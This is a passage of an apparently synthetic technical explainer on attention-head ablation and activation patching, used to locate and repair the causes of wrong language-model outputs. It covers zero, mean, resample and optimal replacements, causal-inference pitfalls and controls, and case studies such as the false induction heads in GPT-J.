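# Attention-Head Ablation as a Way to Find and Repair the Causes of Faulty Model Outputs

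## What is removed when an attention head is ablated?

Attention-head ablation is a way to find out what one small part of a language model contributes to its output. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to copy information from some words to others. To ablate a head, an experimenter runs the model, overwrites that head's output with something uninformative, such as zeros, and checks how the answer changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Researchers mostly use it to find the heads a model needs for something it does well, but it can also be applied to mistakes. If a model's wrong answer becomes correct when a head is ablated, the head appears to be the cause of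 the error and ablating it appears to be a repair. Whether either is true depends first on what the ablation removed.

Researchers began removing attention heads in 2019 to find out how many a model can spare. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros and found that only 8 of the 96 encoder heads in a translation model made a statistically significant difference to its score. Removing four of those eight raised the score. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model and lost 0.15 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations), but they kept training the encoder as they pruned, so the remaining heads could adapt. Researchers later used head removal to test causal claims about particular behaviours,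 and then to control those behaviours. Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace this history in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, up to the suppression of toxic outputs.

### From tokens to logits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The layers then update the vector at every token position by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every component takes its input from it and adds its result back. Following *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), one can write the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

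$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_k a_i^{(\ell,k)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

The layer's $k$-th attention head adds $a_i^{(\ell,k)}$, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block adds $m_i^{(\ell)}$. The MLP block is a feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately, so only the heads carry information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. If the model always picks the most likely token, the next token is the one with the highest logit.

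Each head does two jobs, and Elhage and colleagues stress that they are separable. One is to set the attention pattern, that is, how much weight each earlier position gets. The head computes a query vector for the present position and a key vector for every position up to and including it, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights summing to one. The other job is to determine what gets copied. The head multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position by a value matrix, mixes the results according to the weights $A_{ij}$, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix:

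$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O r_i$$

This last vector is what the head adds to the residual stream, and it is what ablation ordinarily replaces.

### One ablation, step by step

In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of an observer turning round in a room and asked what the observer sees at the end. In one prompt, the observer first sees a receiver, turns right by 180 degrees and sees a clock, turns left by 180 degrees and sees the receiver again, then turns right by 0 degrees. The correct answer is "receiver", but the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "clock".

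The natural quantity to track is the margin, the logit of the correct answer ("receiver") minus the logit of the wrong one ("clock"). It is negative here because the model gives "clock" the higher logit. The logits below are invented for illustration.

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the margin at the position where the answer comes next. Say "receiver" scores 13.3 and "clock" 14.1, which gives −0.8.
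2. Run the model on the same prompt again, and when the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite the head's output.
3. Let all later layers recompute from the altered residual stream.
4. Read the two logits again. If they are now 13.2 and 13.0, the margin is +0.2 and "receiver" has overtaken "clock".

The third step matters more than it seems to. Apart from a normalisation step, the margin is a linear function of the final residual stream, so a head's addition to the stream has a direct share in it:

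$$M = (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot x_{\text{final}}, \qquad \text{direct share} = (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot a$$

Here $u$ is the vector that converts the stream into a given token's logit, and $a$ is the head's output at the answer position. Ablation removes the head's direct contribution, but it also changes the input to every later component that used the head's output. Those components may then add something different, sometimes enough to make up for the loss. The measured change in the margin includes both effects.

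Experimenters can limit the recomputation. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which records every head's attention weights in a normal run and reuses them in the ablated run. Later heads then keep their original patterns, and only the content they copy can change. Full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results in that study, but they may differ elsewhere, because later heads can shift their attention only under full ablation.

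The second step is also easy to implement incorrectly, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports this error in existing code. Many implementations join the mixtures $r$ of all heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix, instead of computing each head's output separately. Each head has its own slice of the vector before this multiplication, but every channel of the result contains contributions from all heads. Code that zeroes a head-sized slice of the attention block's final output therefore removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

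Huang compared the two versions on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, using a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of four words. The heads' effects under the faulty version were almost uncorrelated with those under the correct one (r = 0.057), and the two versions' five most important heads had none in common. On a second model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. The mistake produces no error message and yields a plausible ranking of heads, so a claim that a particular head causes a faulty output is unreliable until someone has checked where the code intervenes. Huang's check, which is simple to copy, confirms that the chosen slice of the projection's input is zero, that all other channels are unchanged, and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

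### The whole output or only the pattern

An attention head chooses which positions to attend to and copies information from them, and an experimenter can disable the first job while leaving the second intact. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports doing this by setting a head's query and key matrices to zero. Ignoring bias terms, every position then gets the same score, so the softmax gives them equal weights and the head copies an equal mix of information from all positions so far. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes imposing uniform attention on all of a model's heads at once. Replacing each head's attention pattern with its average over a test set led to the same result.

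A head with a flattened attention pattern is still active because its output still depends on the input. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) writes the head's mixture under a fixed pattern $P$ as $PV$, where the values $V$ still come from the input. Suppose a head in the receiver example puts nearly all its weight on "clock" and copies that word to the answer position. Removing the head's output stops the copying, whereas flattening its pattern makes it copy a blend of all the earlier words, in which "receiver" occurs twice and "clock" once. If both interventions corrected the answer, misplaced attention would be a plausible cause. If only removal did, the cause would more likely be something the head adds to the stream whatever its pattern.

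A method's name can be misleading about what it removes. Yang and colleagues ablated heads with a procedure called "undifferentiated attention", which sounds like flattening the attention pattern. It multiplies the query, key, value and output matrices by a very small number. Because the value and output matrices shrink too, the head's contribution almost vanishes, and the effect should be close to replacing its output with zeros.

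### What goes in the head's place

An experimenter who replaces the whole output still has to choose a replacement. Zero ablation overwrites the output with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with the output that the same head produced on another input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of the heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, offers a useful way to see the difference. Split a head's output on input $x$ into its average $\mu$ and a deviation $\delta(x)$ specific to that input. Then the choices come to this:

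| Ablation | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\mu + \delta(x)$ | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mu + \delta(x)$ | $\mu$ |
| Resample | $\mu + \delta(x)$ | $\mu + \delta(x')$ |

Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove the head's information about the current input. Zero ablation also removes the part of the head's output that is the same for every prompt, which later layers may rely on. Resample ablation adds information about a different prompt $x'$. The three methods can therefore give different results for the same head.

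Resampling is one case of a broader technique, activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, pastes one of them into a run on the Colosseum prompt, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts share their grammar and topic, so the patch varies only the landmark. Replacing the activation with zeros would have removed everything the component carried, including the information that the sentence is in English.

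Patching can go in either direction between a clean run, which by convention shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted run, which is an altered version of it. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

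To study a faulty output, researchers can treat the failing run as the corrupted run and use a similar prompt that the model answers correctly for the clean run. Denoising then tries to repair the error directly by replacing a head's activation in the failing run with its activation from the clean run. Ablating the head in the failing run is cruder because it removes the head's contribution without supplying a correct one, so any improvement has to come from the rest of the model.

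A suitable twin is not always easy to find. Yang and colleagues made theirs by reversing the direction of the last turn, and measured each head's effect as

$$\phi = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{clean}}}{M_{\text{corrupted}} - M_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $M$ is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus that of the corrupted prompt's answer. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 that it moved the margin all the way to its corrupted value. The receiver prompt breaks this scheme. Turning left by 0 degrees leads to the same view as turning right by 0 degrees, so both versions have the same answer, and the researchers filtered such pairs out. Anyone who wanted to patch this particular error would need another partner for it, perhaps a rewording that the model gets right. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the quality of answers,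 lists zero ablation as the option for cases where no contrasting pair is available.

### Fixing what counts as the fault

The experimenter has to name the wrong token, the right alternative, the position at which to compare them, and the metric, because "the model got it wrong" is too vague to test.

In the strict sense, ablating a head repairs an output only if it changes the output from wrong to right. Yang and colleagues found a head in the same Qwen model that attends strongly to the word "unknown", which is the required answer when the description does not determine what the observer sees. Ablating the head cut the share of "unknown" answers from 65.78% to 40.73%. This is a large effect, but it is not a repair rate, because "unknown" is the correct answer to some of the prompts and the figure does not separate those from the rest. Measuring the margin between two named tokens avoids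 this problem, but "receiver" may overtake "clock" while a third candidate overtakes both, so the top-ranked token needs checking as well.

The experimenter has to choose where to read the logits and whether to make the replacement at a single token or at all of them. Choosing where to read the logits is simplest when the model answers immediately. Yang and colleagues confined their analysis of heads to direct answers and compared only first tokens. When a model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it answers, the error may have arisen long before the answer, and the experimenter has to decide which token to call the faulty one.

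Accuracy is a poor metric for this purpose. On a set of prompts that the model gets wrong, accuracy starts at zero and stays there until an ablation makes an answer correct. Huang had the same problem with an addition task. GPT-2 small solved 0.0% of the problems, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, but the log-probability of the correct answer could still rise or fall. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a threshold can mislead even when an ablation crosses it. When many components each contribute a little, the one that happens to cross the threshold looks like the only one that mattered.

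They prefer the logit difference, which is another name for the margin, because it registers partial effects and ignores components that raise both answers equally. But it can make damage to the model look like a repair. A failing model scores the wrong token higher than the correct one, so any intervention that damages the model indiscriminately, and pushes its predictions towards uniformity, will shrink the wrong token's lead. If the damage is so severe that all tokens score alike, the margin is exactly zero, which is an improvement on −0.8. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two answers separately. In the invented example, the logit of "clock" fell by 1.1 and that of "receiver" fell by 0.1. The margin alone would not have shown that the ablation did nothing to strengthen the correct answer.

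## If removing a head corrects an error, did that head cause it?

Suppose a model answered "clock", an experimenter ablated one head, and the correct answer, "receiver", became the top-ranked token. It is natural to conclude that the head caused the error. Written out, the reasoning is this:

1. With the head active, the model gave the wrong answer.
2. With the head's output replaced, and the prompt and the weights unchanged, the model gave the right answer.
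3. If an outcome would not have occurred without a certain factor, that factor was a cause of the outcome.
4. Therefore the head was a cause of the wrong answer.

Lawyers call the third premise the but-for test. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Oxygen passes the but-for test for every house fire, so an investigator who named it as the cause would be right in a sense but wouldn't have explained why that particular house burned.

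A repair shows that the error depended on the head in this run and with this replacement for the head's output. On another prompt, the rest of the model may push more strongly towards the wrong answer, and removing the same head will then leave the answer wrong. A different replacement can reverse the sign of an effect. In an experiment described in the forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, zeroing one head lowered the activity of an internal feature by 57%, while substituting the head's average output raised it by 7%.

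Correcting an error by removing a head does not show that the error began at that head, that the head represents the mistake, or that removing a different head would not have worked. Quirke (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it reliably damages that behaviour, but this does not show what information the component carries or why the model needs it. Quirke studied heads that models need for correct answers, but the same limit applies when the behaviour is a mistake.

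### Two heads that both pass

Suppose an error has a margin of −0.5. Head A contributes −1.5, head B −0.6, and all other components together +1.6. For simplicity, this example assumes that the contributions add up and that removing a head does not change what later components contribute.

| Head removed | What remains | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 − 1.5 − 0.6 | −0.5 | wrong |
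| A | 1.6 − 0.6 | +1.0 | right |
| B | 1.6 − 1.5 | +0.1 | right |

Removing either head repairs the output, so an experimenter who tried B first could conclude that B caused the error and never test A. The error occurs only when both heads are active. The margin is +0.1 with only A active and +1.0 with only B active. Both heads count as causes under the but-for test, even though A contributes two and a half times as much as B.

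The test also has a threshold built into it. Any head that contributes less than −0.5 passes, while a head that contributes −0.4 fails, although it pushes in the same direction. If the other components gave +1.4 instead of +1.6, removing B would leave the margin at −0.1 and the answer would stay wrong. B would no longer count as a cause, even though nothing about B had changed. (The test can miss causes altogether when a backup head takes over from the one removed.)

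If the other components had contributed +2.2 instead of +1.6, the answer would have been right with both heads active. One could therefore also attribute the error to weak support for the correct answer, perhaps because an MLP block failed to supply a fact. An experimenter who only removes heads will not find this explanation, because a missing contribution cannot be removed.

Removing a single head can reveal little about which head is responsible for a behavior. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Removing the strongest one, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1%. Keeping Head 3 and removing all the others gave almost the same accuracy, around 98%. Head 3 was nearly sufficient for the task, yet removing it had little effect because the weaker heads could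 together make up for its loss.

### What else can turn a wrong answer right

A head may simply pass on a fault that arose earlier. Suppose an early layer miscalculates which way the observer is facing and writes the equivalent of "facing the clock" into the residual stream. A later head reads this and copies "clock" to the answer position, as it should given that input. Removing the head blocks the wrong word and may repair the output, but the miscalculation remains, and other heads may pass it on in other prompts. To check for an inherited fault, an experimenter can leave the head active and patch the residual stream just before it with activations from a similar prompt that the model gets right. If the head then supports the right answer, the fault was in its input.

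It also helps to know at which tokens the head matters. Quirke zeroed heads at every position, then restored their original output at only the prompt tokens or only the answer tokens. For one head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the model needed for adding and subtracting clock times, restoring the prompt tokens undid 82% of the damage and restoring the answer tokens undid 6%. For a late head that the model needed for ordinary arithmetic, restoring the prompt tokens undid only 2%. The early head contributes while the model processes the question, and the late one while it produces the answer. This test narrows down when a head matters but doesn't identify what information it carries.

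Removing a head may also push the model towards one answer whatever the input. For example, suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have "yes" as the correct answer. It says "no" too readily, and gets 30 of the 50 "yes" questions and 45 of the 50 "no" questions right. Removing a head raises the score of "yes" on every question, so the model now gets 45 "yes" questions and 30 "no" questions right. An experimenter who tested only the 20 "yes" questions that the model used to miss would report that the removal repaired 15 of them, or 75%, even though overall accuracy did not change. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by also testing prompts on which the other answer is correct.

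Finally, removing the head may do general damage, which can raise accuracy as well as the margin. If a misleading prompt has lowered a model's accuracy on two-way questions to 35%, damage that makes the model guess at random would raise it to 50%. A few removals may be enough to do serious damage. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing one induction head from Llama-3.1-8B had a minimal effect on inputs that contained a pattern, but removing more than three effectively disabled the model's ability to detect the patterns. The paper concludes that controlling the model by ablating heads is difficult because ablation "easily breaks" it.

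### False induction heads in GPT-J

The best-documented attempt to attribute a class of wrong answers to particular heads concerns models that imitate mistakes in their prompts. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a series of labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. The labels in each prompt were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, with every vegetable labelled "sport", for example. The head experiments used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, which is small and old by current standards.

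With 40 examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy averaged 28 percentage points lower when the labels were false than when they were correct. The model could have been copying the false labels or guessing because it was confused. To find out which, the researchers counted how often the model chose the specific wrong label that the examples implied in tasks with more than two labels. This rate rose steadily to twice its initial value as they added examples, so the model was copying.

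To find where the copying happens, they then used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into logits after each layer, as if the model stopped there. In GPT-J, accuracy on the two kinds of prompt was similar up to about layer 13 and then diverged on nearly all the datasets. Stopping after 16 layers gave better answers to the false prompts than running the whole model. Zeroing all the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy on false prompts from 37.4% to 47.6%, whereas zeroing the late MLP blocks raised it only to 38.0%. This suggested that the late heads were responsible, at least in GPT-J. In a larger model, GPT-NeoX, zeroing the late heads did not help (45.2% before and 44.4% after).

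Halawi and colleagues suspected a small number of "false induction heads", which find earlier examples of the same class as the new item and copy their labels. They scored each head $h$ by its attention from the new item $x$ to the label $y_i$ of each example $x_i$:

$$PM^h = \sum_{i:\ \text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{\#\text{labels} - 1} \sum_{i:\ \text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

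A head scores high if it attends strongly to the labels of same-class examples and weakly to the other labels. If the new item is "beet", such a head attends to the false label "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic". The researchers calculated the score on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, then set the values of the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. They tested the altered model on 14 other datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and news topics.

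Removing the five heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false prompts by 38.9% on average. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy on the false prompts and sometimes widened the gap. The researchers chose the heads on one dataset and tested them on others, so the result is less likely to be a false positive from searching hundreds of heads for a repair.

The study also provides reasonably good evidence against the rival explanations. Accuracy on correct prompts fell by only 1.26 points on average after the ablation. If the ablation had merely damaged the model, accuracy on both kinds of prompt would have fallen towards chance, which could have closed the gap by itself. A uniform push towards one label is also unlikely to explain the result, because on two-way tasks the researchers counted an answer as correct when the right label had a higher probability than its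 own median across the dataset. An ablation that made "True" more likely on every input would also raise the median for "True", so it would not improve measured accuracy.

The heads' outputs to the residual stream provide separate evidence. On the toy dataset, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output alone and found that the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, this difference averaged −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the chosen heads lie about sixteen standard deviations above the random average. Because this measurement doesn't involve removing any heads, it supports the causal claim in a way that more removals could not. The heads attend to the false labels and promote them, and the model follows those labels less when the heads are removed.

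The removal did not work everywhere. When only half of the labels were false, the results varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Gap closed by removing the five chosen heads | Gap closed by removing five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Poem-Sentiment (tone of verse) | 66.36% | 17.40% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.59% | 9.09% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 7.69% | −38.46% |
| Ethos (hate speech) | −5.21% | 7.29% |
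| SICK (sentence inference) | −19.68% | −10.99% |

A negative figure means that the gap widened. Removing the suspected heads widened the gap on Ethos and SICK, and removing random heads did better. Across all 14 datasets, removing the suspected heads still closed 15.14% of the gap on average. However, these percentages are unstable when the original gap is small. On MRPC with randomly assigned labels, removing the suspected heads closed 115.79% of the gap, which means that the order reversed, and removing random heads closed 47.37%.

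Halawi and colleagues list several limits of their work. Removing the heads left about three-fifths of the gap, possibly because the researchers had missed some of the components responsible. On the toy dataset, removing 15, 35 or 75 high-scoring heads helped more than removing five, so the five were not the only ones involved. Setting the heads' outputs to zero may also have hurt the model by giving later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, and the researchers suggest using average outputs instead. All the experiments concerned text classification with many false examples. Stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were correct, so copying falsehoods explains only part of the harm done by late layers.

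The falsehoods were in the prompt from the start, which matters when deciding whether the heads are to blame. The heads copied the labels faithfully, and the same copying would have been useful if the labels had been true. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, report that removing a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, bringing it close to random guessing. The five heads in GPT-J can fairly be described as carrying false labels to the answer, but it would be misleading to say that they malfunction or that the model would generally be better off without them. The same goes for heads that researchers blame for hallucinations.

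### Random heads and heads of opposite effect

In a random-head control, an experimenter removes the same number of heads, chosen at random, and measures the same quantity. If this repairs the error about as often as removing the suspected heads does, there is no reason to think those heads in particular caused it.

One random set is a weak comparison, since it may happen to include an important head. With $N$ random sets, a simple calculation gives the probability of doing as well by luck:

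$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random sets that repair at least as much})}{1 + N}$$

If none of 100 random sets matches the effect of the suspected heads, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only one random set, $p$ cannot fall below 0.5. The random heads should also resemble the suspected heads in ways that might matter on their own, such as layer and output size. In GPT-J, zeroing all the late heads helped on false prompts, so zeroing five random late heads might also help a little. Those five would therefore be a stricter baseline than five random heads from anywhere in the model.

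Another check is to remove heads that should have the opposite effect. Suppose that the +1.6 in the earlier example includes +0.8 from a head C, which supports the right answer. Removing C should lower the margin from −0.5 to −1.3, making the error worse. If the margin rises towards zero instead, the rise is probably a general effect of removing a head, which casts doubt on the repairs obtained by removing A and B.

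*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much difference such controls can make. The study tests Geneformer, a transformer that takes as input a list of the genes active in a cell instead of text. Biologists had hoped to use the attention weights of such models to learn which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, removed heads in groups, and measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes respond when another gene is suppressed. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

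| Heads removed | Score | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | – |
| Top 5 | 0.704 | no |
| Top 20 | 0.703 | no |
| Top 50 | 0.701 | no |
| 20 random | 0.697 | yes, worse |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 | yes, better |

The random removals show that the score was sensitive enough to register the loss of heads. The top-ranked heads are also unlikely to have been inactive, because removing them changed the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. So the predictions depended on heads other than those that looked most like carriers of regulatory information. High attention scores did identify influential heads in GPT-J, but only the ablations could establish that.

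The differences in the table are small, and Kendiukhov ablated heads in only one model. No decisive positive control confirmed that the method could recover a known regulatory relationship. The bottom five heads are still a useful warning for anyone looking for the causes of errors. Removing them improved the score by a statistically significant amount, but only by 0.002, and a claim that they cause Geneformer's errors would need much stronger evidence.

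### Same answer, different computation

Even if removing a head works better than removing any of the random sets of heads, that head may have a simpler role than the experimenter thinks. For example, it may make one particular word more likely without carrying the mistaken reasoning that led to that word. In June 2026, Quirke proposed controls for a closely related problem, using Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with seven to eight billion parameters.

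For each type of task, such as arithmetic or clock times, Quirke first used ablation to look for heads whose removal hurt that task more than any other. This produced a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. Linear classifiers could also read information about the task from the activations of the selected heads. Many researchers would conclude from these results that the heads carry the computation, and Quirke tested this by copying their activations from one prompt into another. If a head carries the addition computation, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding.

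In Qwen's clock-time task, transferring the activation raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209. When Quirke instead took the activation from a prompt that required the same computation as the target and differed only in surface form, the increase was 1.338. The first increase is therefore not evidence that the transfer moved the operation. The activation seemed to carry broad information about its source prompt.

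The same-answer control tests whether an effect comes from the answer rather than the operation. The experimenter copies an activation between prompts that share an answer but require different computations, such as "two o'clock plus three hours" and "seven o'clock minus two hours". If this changes the scores about as much as the main experiment did, the original effect may come from the answer. In another experiment with Qwen, a direction inside a head appeared to influence how the model picks an item from an ordered set. Strengthening it raised the score of the source answer by 0.222, but scores changed by a similar amount in the same-answer controls, and the preferred answer never changed on deliberately difficult prompts.

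These negative results do not prove that no attention head carries a transferable operation. The full set of transfer tests covered roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task. Quirke also had no positive case showing that the method can detect such an operation when one is present.

The same-answer control was designed for patching between prompts, but the idea also applies to ablation. In the receiver example, removing the head lowered the logit of "clock" by 1.1. An experimenter could write a second description in which the observer turns differently and ends up facing the clock, then remove the same head. If the logit of "clock" again falls by about 1.1, the head supports the word "clock" whether or not it is the correct answer. The removal would then have corrected the first answer without fixing whatever went wrong in tracking the turns, and it could make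 the second answer wrong.

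## How far does the verdict depend on what replaces the head?

Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the false induction heads in GPT-J, but they suspected that replacing those outputs with their averages would have disturbed the later layers less. No replacement is neutral, because later layers respond to whatever vector takes the place of the head's output.

Replacing a head's output with zeros can put the residual stream into a state it never reaches in ordinary use. Using the head's average output instead keeps whatever the head adds on every prompt, but the average may match none of its real outputs. If a head writes "left" on half of the prompts and "right" on the other half, the average lies between the two. An output taken from another prompt is real, but it brings in information about that prompt.

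### A constant push or a response to the prompt

Suppose a model answers "clock" instead of "receiver", with a margin of −0.6. One head contributes −2.1, and all the other components together contribute +1.5. The table compares two possibilities for that head. The constant head contributes about −2.0 on every prompt. The selective head pushes towards "clock" on some prompts and "receiver" on others, and its average contribution is zero. As in the earlier examples, contributions add up and later components do not change in response.

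| Replacement | Margin with the constant head | Margin with the selective head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6 (wrong) | 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6 (wrong) |
| Zero | +1.5 (right) | +1.5 (right) |
| Mean | 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 (wrong) | 1.5 + 0 = +1.5 (right) |
| Output from prompt B | 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4 (wrong) | 1.5 + 1.2 = +2.7 (right) |
| Output from prompt C | 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 (wrong) | 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 (wrong) |

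The constant head looks essential to the error under zero ablation and irrelevant to it under mean ablation. Both results are accurate. The model would have answered correctly without the head's steady push towards "clock", but that push was hardly any stronger on this prompt than on all the others. Such a push may still be worth finding. If a model answers "no" too readily, the reason may be a head that pushes towards "no" whatever the question, and an experimenter who used only mean ablation would miss it.

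The verdict also depends on which prompts are used for the average. If the experimenter averaged the selective head's output only over prompts on which the model wrongly says "clock", the average would be close to −2.1 and this head would look idle as well. Averaging over similar failures preserves whatever the head does in all of them, which may be the behavior under investigation. It is safer to include prompts with many different correct answers.

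The result of resampling depends on the donor, the prompt that supplies the head's new value. Using prompt B as the donor repairs the error, but using prompt C does not. The correct answer to prompt B may also be "receiver", in which case the new value simply carried the right word over from that prompt. An experimenter can address both problems by using several donors whose answers are neither "clock" nor "receiver" and reporting how many of them repair the output.

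In the forum experiment mentioned earlier, zeroing a head moved a feature's activity in one direction, and substituting the head's average output moved it in the other. A constant contribution from the head might explain this, and the zeros may also have put the model in an abnormal state. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling, so it cannot establish the cause.

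### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a principled way to choose the replacement. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. Deletion is the loss of the head's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value itself. That value can lead the model to treat the prompt as a different one, or it can conflict with what other components carry and produce a state that never arose in training.

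Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information, since none of the replacements depends on the present prompt. If one of them does more harm than another, the extra harm must therefore come from spoofing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output when the constant $a$ replaces the head's output, $L$ measures how far the two outputs differ, and $D$ is the set of prompts. $a^*$ has no closed formula, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the head's average output.

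No other method of this kind does less harm than replacing the head's output with the constant that minimizes expected loss. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the constant is $a$. Zero ablation gives $g(0)$, mean ablation gives $g(\mu)$, and resampling gives an average of $g$ over the head's outputs on other prompts. None of these can be lower than the minimum of $g$.

In a simple additive model, the optimal constant is the average. If the head contributes $h(x)$ to the margin and the loss is the squared change in the margin, the constant $a$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}[(a - h(x))^2]$ is $a = \mathbb{E}[h(x)]$. In real models, the optimal constant differs from the average because later layers do not respond in proportion to their input.

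Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By their account, most of the importance that the usual methods assigned to a typical component came from the replacement rather than the missing information.

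They also compared the rankings with those from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with random names. Optimal ablation agreed best with this benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation). Counterfactual ablation is a sensible benchmark but not ground truth, because it can also introduce misleading information.

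The loss $L$ compares the ablated model's outputs with the intact model's, including its mistakes, so on a set of failing prompts the optimal constant is the one that best preserves the wrong answers. If the error disappears anyway, general damage is an unlikely explanation. Li and Janson mention measuring the loss against the correct answers as a common alternative, but this would be risky when studying errors. If the right answer to every prompt in the set were "receiver", gradient descent could find a constant that makes the model output "receiver". The output would improve because the experimenter had added the answer, and the head might have had nothing to do with the error.

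### States the model never normally reaches

Even values taken from real prompts can combine into activations that a model does not normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose all of a model's normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Resampling a head creates a similar mixture because it places the head's output from one prompt among the activations from another.

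An activation outside the normal range does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers. The danger is that it may activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of that kind. They construct a small network that outputs class A if its three units have any activity in total and class B if they have none. The intervention is meant to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the two classes.

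| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

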